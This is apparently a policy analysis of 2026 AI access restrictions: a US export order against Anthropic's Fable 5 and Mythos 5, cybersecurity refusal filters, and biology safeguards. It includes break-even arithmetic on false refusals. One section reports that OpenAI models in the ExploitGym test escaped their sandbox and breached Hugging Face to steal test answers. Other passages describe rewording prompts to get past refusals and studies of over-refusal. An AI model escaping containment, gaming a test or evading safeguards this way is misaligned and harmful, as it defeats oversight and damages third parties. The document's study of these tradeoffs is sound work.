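### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order applied to a French engineer defending a hospital but not to an American criminal. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used export law because it was the strongest legal power they could use immediately. Export law can restrict what foreigners receive, even inside the United States, but it offers no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American model there.

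The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Checking citizenship at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies also build models into internal tools and automated agents, which pass along requests from whoever uses them. An American company's account could therefore carry requests from its foreign staff.

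The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that barring them might prevent some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards from accessing the models. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter safety classifier.

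### What defenders lost in 19 days

Every customer lost access to Fable 5, but it had been available for only three days and its safeguards already blocked much security work. Opus 4.8 remained available. Some members of Project Glasswing kept the older Mythos Preview, as Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed in heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

Reports conflict about who lost access in Europe. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the organizations cut off. But Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that ENISA was still negotiating the terms of its access shortly before the order. The order may therefore have prevented ENISA from gaining access rather than ended access it already had.

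No one appears to have published an example of a software repair or an investigation that the shutdown interrupted. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, but it doesn't name a project that stopped. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argues that the order did nothing for the people who needed the model to repair software, but the 271 Firefox repairs the article cites came from Mythos Preview, before the order. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped mid-task, but not security work in particular.

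Security teams seldom publicize such problems, so some work probably did suffer. But the direct loss was probably small, because the interruption was short, defenders had other models, and many open-source maintainers already had more reported flaws than they could fix.

The order may do more harm indirectly, if AI companies weaken their models to avoid another one. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organized the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. This fits Stamos's fear, but one company's response to one order doesn't show that other developers have weakened their models.

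As a side benefit of the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses. One proposed criterion is how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. If the government and the company had agreed on such a test before June, the comparison with other models might have settled the dispute in days.

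### Allied defenders and revocable access

Woodward and Rogoyski see the order as a warning to countries that don't produce leading AI models. They argue that access to these models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that a foreign government has now shown it can end that access within days. Attackers could meanwhile keep using open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts, so an allied country that lost access could face stronger attacks while having weaker tools to defend itself.

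Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports the European Commission's objection that the controls should not discriminate. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

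Christakis disputes the popular European view that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. That argument fits the events of June 12 but is weaker after June 26, when the government let selected US organizations return to Mythos 5 first. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. This selective return is better evidence for the argument about dependence than the shutdown was.

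The immediate danger to allies is easy to exaggerate. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the strongest models. They also point out that open-weight substitutes can catch up quickly, though attackers can download them too. But in July, the new open-weight model Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

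Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store open-weight models and maintain the hardware to run them. They put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A stored copy would keep working even if a government later restricted new downloads, which matters because the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July. But a country that relied on a stored copy would fall further behind each time a stronger model appeared.

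The June order could also be an exception, since the government reversed it so quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they can use it. They admit they are generalizing from one case.

### Whether such a rule can be narrow

The AI order was much easier to undo than the other two controls. Anthropic ran the models on its own servers, so it could restore access within a day of getting permission. Weak encryption, by contrast, had spread to millions of computers that no regulator could update. But Anthropic's control of the servers also let the government cut everyone off in one evening.

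The rules also differed in what a seller or researcher had to know in order to obey them:

| Rule | Who could avoid the restriction | What the seller or researcher had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption exception, 1997 | Approved banks and their customers | Whether the bank's website had a special certificate |
| Wassenaar exemptions, 2017 | People helping to repair flaws or respond to incidents | Who would receive the information, and why |
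| Directive of June 12, 2026 | In theory, Americans | The nationality of everyone using the model, even through another program |
| Letter of June 26, 2026 | Trusted partners and their employees | Which organization held the account |

Only the June 12 directive depended on information that the seller could not get in time. In practice, a restriction also covers anyone the seller can't distinguish from its targets. The June 26 letter was narrower because it based access on organizations, which Anthropic had already vetted, and allowed their foreign employees access too.

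Copying the Wassenaar exemptions into the June 12 order would not have prevented the shutdown. A researcher who reports a flaw knows who will receive the report and why, but an AI company asked to fix code must obey the order without knowing whether the user wants to repair the program or find its weaknesses. A workable exemption for AI would probably have to make users state their purpose and penalize them for lying, which is easier when the user is a registered company than when it is an anonymous account.

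A narrow rule was therefore possible for Mythos 5, which only a few known organizations used. Fable 5 was a mass-market product, so no rule based on nationality could have been narrow on the day it took effect. The government could have given Anthropic time to verify business customers, but the suspected danger would have continued in the meantime. It could also have suspended individual accounts while leaving vetted organizations connected. More defenders would then have kept access, but independent researchers would have lost it, much as small foreign websites went without strong encryption in the 1990s.

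## Safety filters that refuse defenders

The export order of June 2026 cut off defenders because of their nationality, whereas safety filters more often do so because of what they ask. A classifier that works only from the text of a request can't check who wrote it or whether that person has permission to test the target system.

### What the text leaves out

A request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws could come from the company that owns the code or from an intruder looking for a way in. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a filter can't reliably infer a user's intention.

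Users' stated intentions don't reliably distinguish defenders from attackers either. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductions. Both asked for the same actions, including collecting files that seemed to contain passwords and deleting the activity logs. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. An attacker who knows this can write the more acceptable introduction.

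Even a detailed policy leaves some requests hard to classify. Anthropic lists reverse-engineering malware as benign but debugging it as prohibited. An analyst's question about why a captured virus keeps crashing in the lab could fall into either category.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Making a classifier stricter stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders, unless the classifier itself improves. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, so a request had to look clearly safe to get through. The company knew that many of the blocked requests would be harmless and expected users to find this frustrating, but accepted this tradeoff to make the model's other abilities widely available.

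The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only a narrow range of behavior, so a minor one may unlock only routine work that falls within the margin. If a classifier blocked only dangerous requests, even a minor jailbreak would unlock something dangerous. Anthropic believes the bypass that led to the June order unlocked only routine work.

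Before Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic added a stricter classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops other attacks.

When safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom probably weren't doing security work. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the safeguards could have rerouted all of it and the average could still have been under 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in one early test Fable 5 had passed routine incident-response and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8.

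Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of its Opus 5 model. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If that is correct, the company has made the filters less of an obstacle to defenders without letting more attackers through. But none of these figures gives the share of defenders' requests that the filters still block.

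The filters also affect people who do no security work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference between their scores should come mainly from the safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

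### How many refusals is one attack worth?

Even an accurate filter refuses many more defenders than attackers, because most people who ask a model about security are not criminals. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of which are malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones. The filter blocks 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

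The filter can still be worth having. It refuses about 53 defenders for each attacker it stops, so stopping an average attacker must prevent more than 53 times the harm that an average refusal causes. If each refusal costs a defender $50 in lost time, the refusals cost about $250,000 in total. The filter then pays for itself if the average attacker it stops would have done more than about $2,600 of damage, which is not much for a successful break-in.

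If nine out of ten blocked attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter stops only about ten of them, and each must have been capable of about $26,000 of damage for the filter to break even. If one refusal in a thousand also delays someone dealing with a live break-in, at a cost of $100,000 each time, those five refusals cost twice as much as all the others together and raise the break-even damage to about $79,000 per attacker.

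Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. A filter that stops 95 petty criminals and misses 5 skilled ones may therefore prevent much less than 95% of the damage.

A developer also has to decide how strict the filter should be. The table compares three invented settings for the same 100,000 requests.

| Filter setting | Attackers stopped | Defenders refused | Extra defenders refused per extra attacker stopped |
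|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 80% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones | 80 | 999 | 12 |
| Blocks 95% and 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 266 |
| Blocks 99% and 20% | 99 | 19,980 | 3,746 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strictest one stops four more attackers and refuses almost 15,000 more defenders. If each refusal costs $50, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if each of those four attackers could do about $187,000 of damage, even assuming none of them could find a substitute. Using a filter can therefore be justified even when widening its safety margin would do more harm than good.

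If a fallback to Opus 4.8 is good enough for four out of five of the defenders whom the middle setting refuses, only 999 lose anything important. The tradeoff also depends on how common attackers are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were malicious instead of 100, the same filter would refuse only about five defenders for each attacker it stopped. Attackers should be much rarer among security firms that a developer has already vetted, so the filter would stop fewer attackers there and refuse more defenders for each one it stopped.

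### How often models refuse defenders

The best measurement of false positives in security work is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It is based on 2,390 prompts collected from students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a false positive.

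The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. A filter with that error rate would refuse about 12,200 defenders in the example above, instead of 4,995. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of requests about analyzing malware and none about log analysis.

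The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But they were probably reacting to more than particular words. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on alarming words and statements of authorization scored only 0.572, while those based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently refused prompts whose overall content resembled something harmful, and it is hard for defenders who study attacks to avoid writing such prompts.

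Students who said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks. Attackers do lie about being authorized, as the Chinese group that misused Anthropic's coding agent did in 2025. Anyone can claim authorization, so the claim is weak evidence of it. If attackers make the claim more often than defenders do, it is a reason to treat a request with more suspicion, but honest users who explain their role are then refused more often too.

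The study has important limits. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe the models defenders use now. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and they also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Most of the comparisons are observational. Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, so the request itself could explain the refusal.

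Campbell and colleagues partly addressed that last problem with a further test. When they removed the statements of authorization, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements caused some of the refusals. But they reworded prompts that a model had already refused, and a model doesn't always respond to the same prompt in the same way, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

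Evidence about newer models is mostly anecdotal. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an exercise at ExtraHop, which sells threat-detection software. Its engineers asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the engineers named the flaw. Most completed the work when the engineers instead gave step-by-step instructions and described the problem as a server making unexpected connections. One major model refused every version.

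Defenders can evidently get some refused requests answered by rewording them, but attackers can do the same. A filter that can be bypassed this way mainly stops people who lack the time or skill to try again, and a defender responding to an attack may have very little time.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, ran into this problem during a real break-in. The attack came from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the classifiers it uses in its public products, and on versions of its models that refused fewer cyber requests, to see the most they could do.

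The models worked in an isolated environment where they could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to get out, and moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and set out to steal them.

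The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models first took over a poorly secured application that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. They then got into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. They collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but the models kept trying until something worked.

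Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly by using a language model to sort through its security alerts. The pattern among the alerts revealed the break-in. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had touched.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent this work to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so no stolen credentials or attack data left Hugging Face. The analysis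 took hours instead of the usual days.

Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so these refusals were mistakes by its standards. The Opus refusals also suggest a limit to the fallback system, because falling back to a weaker model doesn't help if that model refuses the same request.

The harm from the refusals is harder to measure. Hugging Face hasn't reported how much time it lost before switching models, or any damage from the delay. It had an unusually good substitute, since hosting open-weight models is its business and Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 only a month earlier. A hospital or a small manufacturer might have had to read the log by hand.

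The intrusion is also evidence for safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test.

### Competing lessons

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," the company added, and it shared its experience with the providers.

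Others used the case to argue against restrictions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. This is hard to dispute for log analysis, and Anthropic already applies a similar principle to searches for software flaws. But the principle doesn't justify removing all safeguards, because in July the best open-weight models were still clearly worse than the closed ones at carrying out attacks.

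Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that attackers don't respect guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. His company depends on open models, but its experience in July supports at least his point about access.

The consultant Brian Williamson argued more broadly, in a commentary for CEPA, a think tank, that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will get capable models regardless of the rules. He thinks restrictions therefore delay attackers at best and leave defenders behind at worst, so he opposes export restrictions, hasty regulation and barriers to Chinese open models. But even a delay gives defenders time for repairs. The refusals also came from a company's own filters, not from a law, so they are weak evidence against some of the rules he criticizes, such as the European Union's requirement that chatbots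 tell people they are talking to an AI.

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the term for the time that security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work and an analyst has to do it by hand. He thinks this loss was worth accepting while closed models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have now made up most of the gap in reasoning. He argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

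That last claim goes too far. An attacker who can't use the best closed model has to bypass its safeguards or settle for a weaker one. Attackers can also strip the refusals out of an open-weight model, but Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, found that models altered this way had no consistent advantage on security tasks. Still, Bianco's advice doesn't depend on attackers being unaffected. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. Such records would also give developers figures for judging whether a safety margin is too wide.

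Security companies have started to follow similar advice. TechTarget reports that 15 of them formed an alliance in July and proposed a design that lets a security team switch to another AI model when one refuses. This protects customers who can pay for such products, but it doesn't make any filter more accurate.

Linder and colleagues propose improving the filter itself. They would have developers ignore the user's stated purpose and judge a request by its technical content:

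- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Hugging Face's request would probably have scored well on these measures, because reconstructing a past attack helps a defender a great deal and contributes little to a new one. However, the ratings depend on expert judgment, and an attacker can split an attack into steps that each look harmless, as the Chinese group did in 2025.

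To catch that, a developer has to look at many requests together. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across several requests and partly to find false positives. But a company responding to a break-in may not want an outsider to store its logs and stolen passwords for a month. That gives the company a reason to use its own model even if the filter would have allowed the request.

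## Biosurveillance and medical countermeasures

When commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests, the company could switch to an open-weight model. A laboratory designing a vaccine may not have that option, because some developers also remove virus data from open biological models. But much epidemic control work, such as counting cases or testing sewage, needs little of the knowledge that these restrictions withhold. The restrictions hinder defenders more when their work overlaps more with an attacker's.

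| Defense | What AI adds | Overlap with restricted abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks from health records and wastewater | Earlier warnings, better forecasts | Little |
| Identifying unknown or engineered genetic sequences | Recognizing sequences that match nothing in a database | Some |
| Designing vaccines and antiviral drugs | Faster design of molecules that act on a virus | Much |

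### Detecting outbreaks and identifying sequences

PandemicLLM, which researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke published in 2025, predicts whether COVID-19 hospitalizations in a US state will rise or fall over the next few weeks. It outperformed the leading models in the CDC's collection of forecasts. It is built on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, so a limit on the newest models would not have affected it.

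Stronger models can still improve this work. In September 2025, Google researchers described a Gemini-based system that writes and tests scientific software. On past data, 14 of its forecasting programs beat the CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospitalizations. The task required statistics and coding, not virology, so a well-targeted biology filter would allow it, though a very broad one might block it.

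Identifying a virus from its genetic sequence overlaps more with restricted abilities. In 2024 Chinese and Australian scientists used an AI model called LucaProt to search genetic material from soil, water and other samples. They found signs of about 162,000 species of RNA virus, some too unlike known viruses for an ordinary database search to recognize. A model can't learn to do this without virus data. METAGENE-1, an open-weight model from 2025, also needs such data. Its developers trained it on genetic material from wastewater to help detect pathogens. A rule that removed all virus data from the training of such models would remove examples of what they are meant to find. But neither model needs to answer questions about growing or altering a virus, which chatbot filters are mainly meant to block.

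Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and partner organizations reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools had helped them find and fix a weakness in this software. Before the fix, one of the four screening programs they tested flagged only 23% of the test sequences. Afterward, the programs flagged an average of 72% of all the sequences and 97% of those that computer models rated most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the 97% figure depends on those ratings being right.

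They also withheld some of their data. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews requests and grants access in tiers based on how dangerous the material is. The design tools were already open to everyone, including attackers, so a rule that kept only law-abiding researchers from using them would have left the weakness in place.

### Designing drugs and vaccines

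Many drugs work by attaching to a target, such as the protein a virus uses to enter a cell. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 used open-source software to design proteins that attach to 12 targets. Two outside organizations checked the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

One target was a protein from Nipah, a virus that kills a large share of the people it infects. Claude's best design attached about ten times more tightly than the best competition entries aimed at the same part of the protein, though an outside entry aimed at a different part did about as well. A protein that attaches tightly is only a starting point for a drug, which must also be safe and reach the right part of the body.

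Work on medical countermeasures overlaps heavily with what a biology filter is meant to stop, because a tool that designs a molecule to block a virus may also be able to design a harmful one. But defenders don't always need the strongest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test and the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On this task, a scientist would lose only 2.5 points by using Opus 5.5, if its safeguards allowed the request.

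Computing costs are another obstacle. In earlier protein-design work, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target, more than most laboratories can afford. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal model made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times faster on average. If the whole $10,000 had gone to running such models, the same search would now cost about $2,500. Anthropic published the faster code, so it can help small laboratories without access to Mythos, as well as attackers who could already use the original tools.

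### Biological models without virus data

Some developers reduce the danger of open biological models by leaving viruses out of the training data. The best-known case is Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit. The institute trained the model on about nine trillion letters of genetic code from all kinds of living things, but excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model performs poorly on human viruses.

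The exclusion left some medical uses intact. Evo 2's training data still included the genomes of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025, researchers reported using Evo models to design working phages, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural phage. Such phages could eventually help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Work on human viruses is more likely to suffer. EVEscape, a model that Harvard and Oxford researchers published in 2023, learned from virus sequences collected before the COVID-19 pandemic. It was about as accurate as large laboratory experiments at predicting which mutations would help the coronavirus evade the immune system. Such predictions can help vaccine designers prepare for new variants, and a model trained without virus data would be poor at making them. However, there is no good estimate of how many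 vaccine or drug projects have been delayed because Evo 2 lacks this data.

Defenders with the right data, hardware and staff can partly reverse the loss of capability caused by leaving virus data out of a model's training. In 2025, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting virus sequences it had not seen. It was still weak at recognizing coronavirus variants that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An attacker with the same data, hardware and staff could also retrain the model, so leaving out virus data mainly hinders people without those resources.

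### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers after they learned that the model sent biology and chemistry questions to an older model.

Anthropic gave its reasons in August. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker abilities not available elsewhere. As in cybersecurity, the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. The company also cited a US intelligence assessment that several countries probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

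The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers improved the classifier. The broad block instead put most of the burden on biologists. That tradeoff is reasonable if the block is short and biologists can still use an adequate older model, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the block lasts.

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a new classifier. The company had rewritten its rules on forbidden content, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

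Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. In September, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in rerouting for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, so it is little evidence of how the change affected vaccine research. If 100 requests were rerouted before the change and 15 after it, all 15 could come from professional scientists who had not benefited.

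Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests, but did not publish the share that gets through. The change clearly helps patients and students, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether protection against attackers is as strong as before.

Some critics feared that the launch rules would become standard. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, argued that applying them to every new model would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework and slow the discovery of new treatments. The August change addresses much of the complaint about health and coursework, but not the complaint about laboratory research on new treatments.

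### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic worked with the US government to create the Life Sciences Verification Program for laboratories. Approved scientists can use Mythos models and some less capable ones with safeguards that permit professional biology research. Other safeguards, such as those against cyberattacks, stay on.

The program started slowly. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled but that other biologists and chemists would still be limited to the weaker Opus models. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. By November 9, five months after Fable 5's launch, biomedical organizations could apply through an expanded version of the program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

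Five months is short compared with the years it usually takes to develop a drug, and the Opus models remained available for permitted tasks. But five months would have been very long in an epidemic. Coronavirus testing in early 2020 showed that waiting just a few weeks for permission can matter a great deal.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. Requiring a service agreement probably excludes some small laboratories and public health agencies, especially in poorer countries, where outbreaks often begin.

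Neither company has published figures on how much these restrictions hinder medicine, such as the number of refused researchers who later proved legitimate or the time they lost. The best numbers are on the effects of older rules for handling dangerous pathogens.

### What earlier limits on pathogen research cost

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most useful for weapons. Laboratories had to register, and staff needed security checks before handling the agents. Many scientists expected research on these agents to shrink.

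In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, for comparison. After 2002, select-agent research produced more papers and involved more scientists, but funding per published paper rose about two- to fivefold. Researchers also left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

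The rules probably caused only part of the increase. The government spent much more on biodefense after the attacks, including on new laboratories and equipment, and rapid growth in funding often produces less per dollar. Dias and colleagues also counted papers rather than vaccines. Their study is good evidence that the security rules did not stop defensive research, and weaker evidence that they made it more expensive. It also suggests that a government can partly offset a restriction's effect on research by funding more of it.

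A second restriction came in October 2014, when the US government, after safety failures at federal laboratories, paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Critics of this research feared that such a virus could escape. But some of the work was meant to protect people. For example, mice don't normally get sick from MERS, so scientists adapt the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines.

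The government could exempt a project from the pause if it was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and officials later let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 remained on hold until the government replaced the pause with a case-by-case review in December 2017. The exemptions evidently helped, but they also show that the original rule covered much work that officials considered important. Officials could examine each of the 21 projects, but an AI developer that receives millions of biology questions has to approve people or laboratories instead.

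The US National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes matching rules more closely to the danger by extending biosafety oversight to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Anthropic made a similar change the same month, when it allowed more everyday biology and kept virology blocked.

### Does biology favor the attacker?

A common view is that biology favors offense more than software does, and that stricter limits are therefore worth their drawbacks. Much of the argument is that biological defenses take longer to deploy. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but US regulators did not authorize it until December 18. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time.

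The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that even a vaccine ready in 100 days could arrive too late against a fast-spreading virus. If so, giving attackers and defenders a better model helps the attackers more. The break-even formula leads to a similar conclusion, because when defenses are already weak, a restriction can remove more protection before total risk rises.

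Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, which also supports this view, since faster design would have saved almost no time. But the design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, including MERS. An AI filter on virology would mostly harm this kind of slow, early research, and nobody would notice the loss until the next epidemic.

Attackers are also slow. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. It is not known to have killed anyone with either, and it later turned to nerve gas. A large part of the difficulty was a lack of knowledge that people gain only through practice. Anthropic worries that AI could supply some of this knowledge by helping when an unfamiliar process goes wrong.

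A trial in the summer of 2025 tested that worry by giving 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and letting some of them use AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The models were also a year older than Fable 5. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the help would be enough.

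There may also be few attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harm. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five cases of dual-use research among the report's examples. After these cases, Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The research could have contributed to weapons, but the people involved may not have intended to make any.

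If attackers are rare, a filter refuses many scientists for each attacker it stops. Suppose one biology request in a million is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. It then refuses about 53,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one it blocks. If each of those refusals costs $50, the total is about $2.6 million. An epidemic could do a trillion dollars of damage, so the filter would pay for itself if one in 380,000 of the malicious requests it blocked would otherwise have led to an epidemic. In cyber defense, few attacks are severe enough to justify so many refusals.

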